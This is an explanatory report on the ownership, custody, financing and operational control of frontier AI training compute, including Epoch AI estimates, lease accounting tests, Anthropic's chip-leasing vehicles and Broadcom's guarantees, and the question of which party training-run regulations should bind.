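# Ownership and operational control of frontier training compute

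## Who owns AI chips and who trains on them

Companies train AI models on specialised chips, using tens or hundreds of thousands of them in data centres. The chips cost so much, and take so much electricity and building work to install, that the company training a model often doesn't own them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent nearly all the chips they use from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Some of these suppliers in turn rent chips from other companies or borrow money against them. Anyone regulating the training of powerful models therefore has to decide which of several companies the rules should apply to.

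### Accelerators, clusters and training runs

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, which is mostly many multiplications and additions done in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) make up most of the world's supply. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, called the TPU and Trainium.

These chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that collects data on AI, converts them by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is crude because it is based on theoretical peak speed, and Epoch AI cautions that a chip's real usefulness depends on its workload.

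A cluster is a large number of accelerators joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, one of the largest known runs at the time, and late that year it built a cluster of 100,000. Meta may never have used the whole cluster at once. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for a model it never released, used 32,000 chips.

The job itself, when it produces a model, is a training run. The developer feeds the model a huge body of text or other data and, after each portion, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its predictions come out slightly better. This goes on for weeks or months. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, which is roughly

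number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × the fraction of peak speed actually reached.

Elon Musk's company xAI used 20,000 H100s at Oracle to train its model Grok 2. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so a cluster of that size could in theory perform about 4 × 10^19 per second and reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. Real runs are slower because chips wait for data from one another and because training commonly uses 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is about half as fast. At a quarter of the theoretical rate, the cluster would need about twelve days to reach 10^25 operations and about four months to reach 10^26. Legislators have used these two totals to identify frontier training runs, meaning those at or near the largest scale of their day. The totals are counted for each run separately, so the same 20,000 chips could spend four months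 on a thousand small jobs without any of them coming near a legal threshold.

### What developers do with their chips

Developers use accelerators mainly for research, final training runs and inference. Research consists of experiments, many of them small training runs that test an idea before anyone commits to it. The final training run produces the model that the company releases, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. All three can use the same chips, so serving customers leaves less capacity for research, and the capacity available for training depends on how much the developer sets aside that month.

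OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and development (including training) and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which relies on reported figures. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on rented computing that year, so each half comes to about $8 billion. In 2024, research and development took the larger share, and Epoch AI's earlier work found that most of that share went to experiments rather than final training runs. The final runs, which the laws single out, therefore probably accounted for well under half of OpenAI's chip use in 2024.

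Anthropic spends a larger share of its compute budget on research than OpenAI does. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 ahead of a planned IPO, Anthropic reported spending $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the 2026 sum went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). The two companies' splits are only loosely comparable, because Anthropic's customer share is an estimate and covers six months, while the OpenAI figures cover whole years.

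Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own cloud services and run those models on their own chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the developer may be unable to move that capacity to research. It might add as much as a quarter to OpenAI's computing total, and Epoch AI probably leaves it out. It made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total in 2025, and Epoch AI counts it because Anthropic pays for the chips and books all of the revenue.

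### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It starts from sales of accelerators by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon and assigns them to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide, which would give the five about 14 million.

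Epoch AI attributes ownership without strict legal criteria, and warns that some of the capacity it assigns to a technology company may belong partly to a data centre developer or to outside investors, often through a company set up solely for that purpose. Some of xAI's data centres were owned this way. A strict count of legal title might therefore give the five companies less than 71%. The estimates also exclude chips smuggled into China, and they classify chips by owner, regardless of the country the chips are in.

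Some AI chips that have been sold are not yet running, because chips spend weeks or months in transit or installation after a sale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were working at the end of 2025 if the delay is about three months, or about 12 million if it is six months.

### Who uses them

Epoch AI's second set of estimates covers the capacity that five developers could use for research, training and inference, regardless of who owned it. The table lists those figures alongside the holdings of each developer's own corporate group, all in H100-equivalents for December 2025.

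| Developer | Used (median) | 90% interval | Owned by its own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | very little |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | about 4,980,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | very little |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | about 2,310,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | about 554,000 at its main sites |

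(The Google and Meta holdings include chips not yet installed. A newer run of the model for SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until the rocket company SpaceX bought it, gives 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000.)

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million probably in operation. The remaining capacity serves cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media feeds. The five are the largest American developers that Epoch AI has modelled so far, and the total excludes Chinese developers and the in-house laboratories of Amazon and Microsoft.

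Of the three largest estimates, OpenAI's is the best founded, because OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that power into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix. As a check, it also makes an estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, which gives a similar result of 1.64 million. The Anthropic estimate has a weaker source, a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That figure deserves some suspicion because it comes from a competitor and is hard to reconcile with reported spending. Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but according to the memo it had roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's power. However, a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents of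 Trainium chips by the end of 2025, so a total above a million is plausible.

For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts instead with all the computing capacity Google owns, 4.98 million H100-equivalents. It assumes 69% of this is running, which leaves 3.42 million. Google has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall, which gives 1.58 million. The interval is wide, from 1 million to 2.5 million, because the estimate depends heavily on these two guesses. The estimate for Meta has the same weakness, and Epoch AI calls its assumption about the laboratory's share of Meta's chips "pretty rough". SpaceXAI's estimate has the narrowest interval because its parent company has made statements about its Colossus data centres near Memphis.

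Even with errors of this size, the last column of the table shows that cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. In 2025, these partners were mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (an accelerator rental company) for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. Ownership grew more concentrated over 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI's use of compute grew about seventeenfold even though it bought hardly any chips.

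Developers inside larger groups mostly use the group's chips, but these groups also rent capacity to and from other companies. Google rents capacity to Anthropic and Meta, and has arranged to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026. Meta has also signed deals with Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, which, like CoreWeave, specialises in renting out accelerators. SpaceX, until recently the clearest case of a company that trained on its own machines, now has agreements to rent capacity to Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI.

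Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its competitors, investors and customers. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things about its business that would help them compete, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's response is a programme called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as setting up its own data centres. However, outside partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity from them. This should give Anthropic more control over the machines it uses, though it will not own them.

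### The parties to a training run

Behind a single run there can be as many as seven parties.

- The chip seller, such as Nvidia or AMD, supplies the accelerators.
- The owner holds legal title to them.
- The lender finances the purchase and may take the chips as security.
- The landlord provides the building in which they stand, often with its power supply.
- The compute provider houses and runs the accelerators and supplies their use to others.
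- The developer decides on the training run, designs it and directs it.
- The host state is the country on whose territory the machines are.

One company can hold several of these roles, and until 2026 xAI held three or four of them at its Colossus sites. Colossus 1, the older of the two, has more than 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI assumes that xAI had both sites to itself until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of the newer site. The chips, the building and the country stayed the same. A law that put duties on the owner would have applied to SpaceX both before and after the deal, while one that put them on the developer would have applied first to SpaceX's own laboratory and then to Anthropic.

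## Ownership, custody, operation and use told apart

Control of a cluster can mean five things: legal title, custody, technical administration, direction of the workload, or the power to withdraw. One company may hold all five, but a rental contract usually divides them among several. After Anthropic rented Colossus 1, for example, both Anthropic and SpaceX controlled the site, in different senses.

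### Five kinds of control

The holder of legal title owns the accelerators in law and can sell them, borrow against them and choose whom to rent them to. The owner knows what it bought and what its customers owe, but title doesn't let it see the jobs running on the machines. Once it has rented them out, it can stop a job only if the contract allows. Title can also pass to another company while the machines stay in place and keep running. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026), American data centre developers aim for this because moving a data centre within a corporate structure can trigger tax and regulatory problems. Some sites now have one borrower for the campus and another for the computing equipment in it.

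Custody is physical possession of the machines, including control of the building, power, locks and on-site staff. The custodian can unplug a machine, carry it away or keep other people out. The custodian can also count the racks and read the electricity meter, which shows roughly how hard the machines are working but not what they are computing.

Technical administration means managing the firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware), the network, the user accounts and the scheduler, which assigns jobs to servers. An administrator can stop any job by locking an account, cutting the cluster off from the internet or wiping a server, but it normally doesn't choose which jobs run. It can see who logs in and which machines are busy, and how much more it can see depends on how the compute is supplied.

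Operational control, or direction of the workload, is the power to decide what job runs on a cluster and to start, change or stop it. The company with this control picks the model, the data and the length of the run. Only that company can be sure what the run is for and how many operations it will take. It can prevent the run by not starting it, but it can't keep machines that someone else is entitled to take back. Two companies can direct work in the same building. In a prospectus passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), SpaceX describes training its own Grok 5 at Colossus II while supplying capacity there to Anthropic.

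The power to withdraw is the legal or technical ability to take a cluster away from its user. It may come from a contract clause, a lender's rights after a default, or the password needed to disable the customer's accounts. According to *Anthropic, Amended*, in the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), either side can end Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other. SpaceX could therefore end Anthropic's access under the first agreement by early April 2027 without knowing anything about the jobs it was interrupting. At full delivery, the two agreements are worth about $3.1 billion a month.

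Withdrawing access to a cluster stops the run there, but not necessarily the training itself. During a run, developers regularly save the model's current state in a file called a checkpoint. A developer that keeps a copy elsewhere can resume training from it if other machines are available.

### Forms of supply

Compute providers sell capacity in several forms, which differ in how much of the technical administration the customer takes over.

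The customer operates the least itself when it uses a managed training service. The customer supplies data and either its own training code or a choice of settings, and the provider picks the machines, runs the job and returns the finished model. The customer may never learn which servers the provider used.

With virtual machines, the provider installs a hypervisor, a program that divides a physical server into several simulated ones. The customer loads an operating system and its own software onto a simulated server and administers it like a physical one. The provider still runs the hypervisor and can pause or delete the virtual machine.

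Bare metal removes that layer, so the customer gets the whole server without the provider's software on it. The provider still owns or houses the hardware, replaces broken parts and runs the network. It can usually also restart or reinstall a server through a small management processor that works independently of the customer's system.

"Bare" is relative, though. CoreWeave uses no virtual machines, but its customers reach their servers through Kubernetes, a program for distributing work across many machines, according to notes by Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing. CoreWeave also manages the hardware over its lifetime and guarantees exclusive access to only some of the GPUs each month, "perhaps 95%" by Lockwood's estimate.

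A customer does the most itself when it leases a hall and brings its own chips. The landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and the customer installs the accelerators, designs the network and runs everything on it. The analyst Bajarin (2026) argues in *The Hyperscaler Capacity Partner Hierarchy* that the largest cloud companies prefer this to renting complete clusters when they can't build in time themselves. A provider of complete clusters has to charge for the risk that its hardware will sit idle or lose value quickly. Renting only the hall avoids that charge and keeps the cloud company in control of the computing.

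Anthropic Direct is close to this form, except that Anthropic leases the chips too and the companies that operate the sites have custody. The first site opened this year, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

The customer decides what to train in all of these forms, including the managed service. The forms differ in how much of the machinery the customer runs itself, and therefore in how much the provider could learn or interfere with.

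### A site with 100,000 chips

In a hypothetical example, different parties hold different kinds of control over one site. A landlord owns a building with a large power connection. A cloud company rents a hall there and fills it with 100,000 H100s, bought with a loan from a lender that takes the chips as security. A lab rents the whole cluster as bare metal for three years. The contract lists the servers by serial number. The cloud company may replace them only when they fail and may not let anyone else use them.

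The invented cluster is a realistic size. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. At half its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the invented cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days.

| Party | Legal title | Custody | Technical administration | Direction of the workload | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
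| Lender | None, but a claim on the chips as security | None | None | None | Yes, if the cloud company defaults |
| Landlord | The building | The building and its power supply | None | None | Yes, if the cloud company breaks its lease on the hall |
| Cloud company | The chips | The hall and the machines in it | Firmware, network, customer accounts | None | Yes, if the lab breaks the contract |
| Lab | None | None | Scheduler and software on the servers | All of it | None (it can only leave) |

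Three parties can take the cluster away, but only the lab can decide to train a model on it. The three parties' ability to withdraw it has limits. For example, the landlord can physically cut the electricity at any time, but it will owe heavy damages if it has no legal ground to do so.

### The accountants' test

Accountants already have a test for who controls a machine that one company owns and another uses. A company that rents equipment must decide whether its contract is a lease, which normally goes on the balance sheet as an asset and a debt, or a service, which is usually recorded as an expense over time. Most countries outside the United States follow the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases* (IFRS 16). American companies follow ASC 842, which has nearly the same wording, as the extracts in Deloitte's *3.2 Definition of a Lease* show. Under both,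 a contract is a lease if the customer pays to control the use of a particular asset (an "identified asset") for a set time. The customer has that control if it can obtain substantially all the economic benefits from using the asset and can direct its use.

An asset is identified if the contract specifies it, as the lab's contract does by serial number, or if the supplier hands over a particular machine. It is not identified if the supplier has a real right to swap it for another. That right is real only if the supplier can make the swap throughout the contract and would gain more from it than it costs. A right to replace broken machines doesn't count.

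This standard is hard for a supplier to meet, as the committee that interprets IFRS 16 showed in a 2023 decision. A supplier provided 100 bus batteries for ten years and could swap them at any time, but it expected to profit from a swap only after a battery had been in use for three years. The committee therefore decided that each battery was an identified asset. Similar reasoning would apply to a cloud company that hoped to replace ageing accelerators in the last year of a contract.

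The committee examined the batteries one by one because each worked in its own bus. Accelerators in a training cluster depend heavily on one another, so an accountant might instead treat the cluster as a single asset. That could change the answer, because swapping one server from a stock of spares is far cheaper than moving 100,000 networked chips.

Economic benefits include whatever the customer gains by using the asset, holding it or subletting it. The lab has exclusive use of the chips, so it gets substantially all of these benefits. The cloud company's tax credits for buying the chips don't count against the lab, because they come from ownership and not from use. The cloud company also gathers a great deal of data on how 100,000 chips perform. A supplier might claim that such data is one of the economic benefits, and that the customer therefore doesn't get substantially all of them. Deloitte's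 *3.4 Right to Control the Use of the Identified Asset* lists this among the points that companies and accountants are still debating.

Directing the use of an asset means deciding how and for what purpose it is used, and being able to change that decision during the contract. The lab decides which models to train, when to train them and whether to run the machines at all. The cloud company's maintenance work doesn't count as directing, even if it is essential. Restrictions that protect the supplier, such as a ban on using the cluster for cyberattacks, don't count either, since the lab still makes every decision within them.

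The closest parallel in the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 16 Leases Illustrative Examples* is a power plant that the supplier owns, operates and maintains. The customer has rights to all the electricity and tells the supplier when to generate it and how much, so the customer controls the plant's use and the contract is a lease. If the contract had fixed the timing and quantity in advance, it would have been a service contract.

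By this test the lab leases all 100,000 chips and controls their use, regardless of who holds title or custody. In one of the IFRS Foundation's examples, servers stand on the customer's premises, but the supplier decides how they carry the customer's data and may reconfigure or replace them. The customer does not control the servers, so it is buying a service. Under the previous American standard, a customer could be leasing equipment because it controlled physical access to it and took more than a minor part of its output. Deloitte explains that under ASC 842 access alone no longer determines whether a contract is a lease.

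The power to withdraw also has little effect under IFRS 16. If only the supplier may end a lease early, the lease term still covers the full period, so a lab could report a three-year lease on a cluster that its supplier could reclaim next month. But the lease term ends once both sides can leave without a significant penalty. The 90-day clauses between SpaceX and Anthropic might shorten a lease in this way, but a penalty includes wider economic losses, and either company could lose a lot by leaving.

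Companies also classify similar contracts differently. PayPal counts data centres among its leases, while its competitor Block records the cost of such facilities as a product development expense, according to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026). CoreWeave reports its GPU rental revenue as service revenue and shows no lease income, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed, as a customer, about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, Global Data Center Hub reports. An outsider can't reliably tell from the word "lease" or "service" in a company's accounts who directs the work on a cluster.

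### Idle chips, swapped servers and a foreclosure

In the invented example, the accounting test and ordinary speech agree that the lab is in charge. Changes to the facts pull them apart.

If the lab leaves half the chips idle, an engineer would say it is training on 50,000 chips, and the run to 10^26 operations would now take about 47 days. The accounting would stay the same, because the test concerns the lab's rights, not how it uses them, and keeping others off a machine counts as a benefit. The IFRS Foundation reasons the same way about a customer that rents rail cars and leaves some empty. If the lab sublets the idle half to another developer, its own contract remains a lease of all 100,000 chips, although the other developer is now training on half of them.

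A cloud company's right to swap servers can make a contract a service rather than a lease. Replacing failed machines does not have this effect. But suppose the company has several identical halls, and the contract lets it move the lab among them whenever that helps it fill the space. If it could save the lab's work, restart it elsewhere and profit from the move, the right may be substantial enough that the contract identifies no particular chips and so is a service. In accounting terms, the lab would then control none of the hardware, even though it trained the same model with the same code. Many customers of managed services and pooled cloud capacity are in this position. Accountants assess the contract when it is signed and reassess it only if the terms change, so an unforeseen swap, even of every server in the hall, would leave a lease in place.

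Foreclosure can change who owns a cluster without changing who houses, operates or uses it. Suppose the cloud company stops repaying its loan on the twelfth day of a training run, and the lender forecloses on the chips. The lender owns them at once, but the machines are still in the landlord's building, and the cloud company's staff still have the administrator passwords. The lender may well want the lab to stay, since the lab's rent is the easiest way to recover the loan. If the lender takes over the contract on the same terms, the run continues and the lab's accounts needn't change. The lender then owns a cluster that is training a frontier model, though it may have no employee who knows what the model is.

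If the lender shuts the cluster down instead, the lease ends and the lab loses the machines. The lab takes its last checkpoint to a second provider and finishes the run there. Each cluster performs about half of the 10^26 operations, so neither provider's records would show a run of that size. The lab would have the complete count because it directed the work on both.

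## Leased chips and the companies set up to own them

The cloud company in the invented example bought its chips with a loan and owned them itself. In many recent deals, the owner is a special-purpose vehicle, a company that investors create to own one set of assets and borrow against them. It typically has one customer and no employees. Anthropic is getting tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips this way, and its prospectus and its suppliers' filings describe the arrangement.

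### How a chip lease works

Suppose a lab wants $1 billion of accelerators but would rather not spend the cash. It signs a five-year lease with a new company set up to own the chips. That company shows the lease to lenders, borrows the $1 billion and pays the chip seller, which ships the machines to a data centre the lab has already arranged. The company uses the lab's rent to pay interest and repay the loan. When the lease ends, the company owns five-year-old chips, and whatever they are still worth goes to its shareholders, who put in a small sum at the start.

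A $1 billion loan at 6% interest can be repaid in five yearly payments of about $237 million. If the lab stops paying after two years, the company that owns the chips still owes about $635 million. If the chips then sell for only $400 million, the lenders lose about $235 million. Chips lose value quickly, so lenders either charge more interest or ask for a guarantor. The guarantor is often a company that profits from the original sale, such as the chip's designer, and it pays only if the lab defaults and reselling the chips doesn't cover the debt.

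Putting the lease, the chips and the debt in one company shows lenders exactly what they are lending against, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). It also lets the guarantor cap what it could owe. As Cape Fear Advisors points out in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, the debt is on that company's books and not the lab's, though the lab may still have to record the lease.

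### Anthropic's two vehicles

Broadcom designs chips for other companies and has worked with Google on several generations of the TPU. In June 2026 it announced a $35 billion deal with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to give Anthropic more than a gigawatt of computing capacity (Broadcom, 2026). The chips are going to sites run by Fluidstack, a data centre company, starting in mid-2026. Apollo (2026) says the capacity is for both training and inference.

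The vehicle buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. According to Epoch AI, it has $34.5 billion of debt in three layers. The A1 lenders put up $6 billion at one percentage point above the yield on US government bonds, and the A2 lenders put up $24 billion at 5.75%. The B lenders, who are repaid last among the lenders if money runs short, put up $4.5 billion at 8.5%. Shareholders, who lose their money before any lender does, contributed about $800 million more, according to press reports cited by Cape Fear Advisors. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment securing it.

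Broadcom guarantees the A1 and A2 debt but not the B debt, which the June announcement didn't make explicit. Campbell and Pau's *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* described the guarantee as a risky way to sell more chips. Press estimates put it at $30 billion to $31 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found the actual limit, $29 billion, in Broadcom's quarterly report, which refers to Anthropic only as "a customer". Broadcom's exposure grows as the racks are installed and shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent.

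The interest rates give a rough idea of what the guarantee is worth. A2 lenders accept a rate 2.75 percentage points lower than B lenders do, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. That is an upper limit, because A2 lenders also get paid before B lenders and would accept a lower rate even without the guarantee.

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease itself or arrange for the racks to be sold. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom covers any shortfall they face, up to its limit. Suppose the vehicle has borrowed the full $34.5 billion, has repaid none of it, and sells the racks for $10 billion. Broadcom would pay $20 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would recover everything, and the B lenders would get nothing from the sale. On these assumptions, the A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion, so they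 have little financial reason to care what Anthropic does with the chips. Broadcom and the B lenders have more reason to care, but they are concerned with whether Anthropic can pay, and training a dangerous model would not necessarily affect that.

A second vehicle followed on 26 October, the day Anthropic's prospectus became public. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), it will buy chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. The three banks are arranging the loans that have first claim on the assets, and Blackstone has committed to lend money that ranks behind them. Broadcom's guarantee equals the full amount of the first-claim loans, which the announcement doesn't give.

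### Paying rent with notes

An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly fees under an equipment lease, and Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of those fees. Anthropic receives no money under this arrangement, although some reports call it a loan. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the agreement as ruling out any payment in cash.

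The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds each quarter's interest to the debt instead of paying it when due, so a $1 billion note at 9% would grow to about $1.09 billion after one year and $1.56 billion after five, if still outstanding. Broadcom may be able to convert the notes into Anthropic shares. Anthropic doesn't expect to issue any notes before its IPO is complete.

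Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, and the notes could cover about a third of that, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report on the prospectus. Some of the rent may be for equipment the October vehicle will own, because the vehicle is part of the same supply agreement. If so, Anthropic's notes wouldn't satisfy lenders who expect cash, so Broadcom or a financing partner would presumably have to supply the cash.

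Certain missed payments or other breaches could make a large part of Anthropic's lease obligations due at once, when it may already be short of cash, and could also restrict its use of the notes to pay them. Anthropic has already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. According to the prospectus, Broadcom's double role as supplier and financier creates "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing power.

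### Anthropic Direct and the sums in the prospectus

The $125.2 billion lease is part of Anthropic Direct, the programme of partner-run sites. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic wants "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments." It commits to a building first and chooses the chips later, typically 12 to 18 months before it needs them. The Broadcom equipment leases last five years, while some power and building contracts last 20, so Anthropic will keep paying for some sites long after their first chips are obsolete. Anthropic has also itself guaranteed up to $500 million of one data centre provider's contract to buy power.

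Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because they cover different things. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion, made up of $417 billion in signed deals and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. The TPU estimate appears to be separate from the $125.2 billion of rent, despite the similar figures. Forlini dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but Global Data Center Hub gives only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that hadn't begun at that date, so the $417 billion presumably includes contracts from 2026.

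By the end of June 2026, the purchase commitments had risen to about $265.6 billion, in addition to the $321.4 billion of leases not yet begun. Later agreements added about $245 billion. These categories overlap, so adding them up would count some contracts twice. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) is preliminary and may change, and its prospectus leaves the overall total blank.

### Vehicles that own buildings

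Investors use the same structure for the buildings. Epoch AI reports that project companies at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for Anthropic's chips. At one site, Lake Mariner, companies set up by the developer TeraWulf own the buildings and have borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Fluidstack rents the buildings on ten-year leases with options to extend, and supplies the capacity to Anthropic.

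Google guarantees part of Fluidstack's obligations. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination sum that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

A TPU at Lake Mariner could belong to one vehicle and stand in a building owned by another, each with its own lenders and guarantor. If Fluidstack failed, the building housing Anthropic's racks could change tenants, even if Anthropic had paid all its rent.

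Meta could afford to build its Hyperion campus in Louisiana itself, but it is using a joint venture. The venture, announced in October 2025, is 80% owned by funds of the investment firm Blue Owl and 20% by Meta. Its budget of about $27 billion covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the accelerators. Meta manages the property and leases all of it for four years at a time. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years, it may have to make up part of any fall in the campus's value, up to a limit.

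xAI's deal was closer to Anthropic's. Press reports in October 2025 put it at about $20 billion, most of it debt. A vehicle would buy Nvidia chips for Colossus II and rent them to xAI for five years, and the lenders would have a claim on the chips but not on xAI itself. SpaceX now supplies part of that site to Anthropic, so Anthropic may be using chips that belong to neither company.

| Vehicle | Title | Custody | Direction of the workload | After a default or early exit |
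|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first chip vehicle | The vehicle owns the racks | Fluidstack | Anthropic | Broadcom takes over the lease or has the racks sold, and covers the A1 and A2 lenders' losses up to its limit |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf's project companies own the buildings | Fluidstack, as tenant | Anthropic | Google takes over the lease or pays towards the debt |
| Hyperion | The joint venture owns the buildings | Meta | Meta | Meta compensates the venture for lost value, up to a limit |
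| xAI's chip vehicle | The vehicle owns the chips | xAI (now part of SpaceX) | xAI at first, possibly Anthropic for some of the chips now | Lenders can claim the chips |

### Could a vehicle answer for training?

A vehicle with no staff could still carry some legal duties. It could pay an administrator to report to a regulator what it bought, where the racks went and who leases them. This information would be useful, because Cape Fear Advisors had to read several companies' filings to piece together the first Anthropic deal, and one of the most important filings did not name the lessee.

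The vehicle that owns the chips has no engineers and no account on the cluster, so it couldn't count the operations in a training run, test the resulting model or judge whether the run should stop. The lease could require the lab to report its runs to the vehicle, but the vehicle would only forward the lab's statements to the regulator, which could have asked the lab directly.

One argument for putting duties on the vehicle anyway is that its lenders would enforce them, but the lenders could protect themselves without finding out what the lab was training. A fine on a company with $34.5 billion of debt and about $800 million of shareholders' money would soon reduce what the lenders expect to recover. Lenders price risk closely, as the gap between 5.75% and 8.5% shows, so they would refuse to lend until the lab accepted inspections or promised to cover any fines. The promise would satisfy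 them just as well as an inspection and would be much cheaper, so they would have no reason to insist on inspections.

Investors can also easily set up more vehicles. Suppose a law applied to any owner whose chips performed 10^26 operations in one run. Investors could place each of the 16 stages of a financing in a separate company. If a run of 10^26 operations were spread evenly across the 16 companies, each company's chips would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, below even the lower of the two legal thresholds. A legislature could add together the operations of related companies, but it would have to define "related" for companies with different shareholders and lenders, whose main connection is that they lease to the same lab. It would be simpler to count the lab's operations.

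### What a guarantor can decide

No published term gives Broadcom a say in what Anthropic trains as long as Anthropic keeps paying. Rijo notes that Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements, so outsiders can't rule out further conditions. Broadcom's influence comes mainly from Anthropic's dependence on it, since it supplies the chips, collects rent and will hold Anthropic's notes. Google also has several roles. It helped design the chips, backs Fluidstack's rent, competes with Anthropic and owns about 14% of it.

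By taking over the lease after a default, Broadcom would gain the right to use the racks and decide which jobs ran on them. It doesn't train frontier models itself, so it would probably look for another lab to take them. The choice of workload would then pass from Anthropic to Broadcom and on to the new customer, even though the racks might stay in place and Fluidstack's staff might keep running the site. A law aimed at whoever directs the workload would apply to each of them in turn, without a special rule for guarantors. A lender that seized the chips and left them switched off would own them but direct no workload.

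## Reserved and resold cloud capacity

Until this year, Anthropic and OpenAI both got nearly all their capacity through cloud reservations, in which a compute provider sets aside a stated amount of capacity for one customer for a stated time. The provider owns the machines, or rents them from their owner, and keeps them running, while the customer decides what runs on them. From now on, special-purpose vehicles will own many of the chips Anthropic uses.

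### What a reservation promises

A lab that reserved 10,000 accelerators for three years at $2.50 an hour each would owe about $219 million a year, whether or not it used them. If they sat idle 40% of the time, each accelerator-hour it used would cost about $4.17. In return, the chips should be available when a training run is ready to start. A customer without a reservation pays nothing for idle time but may find the provider sold out. Cloud companies also sell spare capacity at a discount but can take it back within minutes, which doesn't suit a job that needs thousands of chips for months.

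Large developers often commit to spending a set amount instead of reserving particular machines. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in a draft of its prospectus, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). If Anthropic had promised to spend $10 billion with Google and used only $7 billion worth of services, it would owe the other $3 billion.

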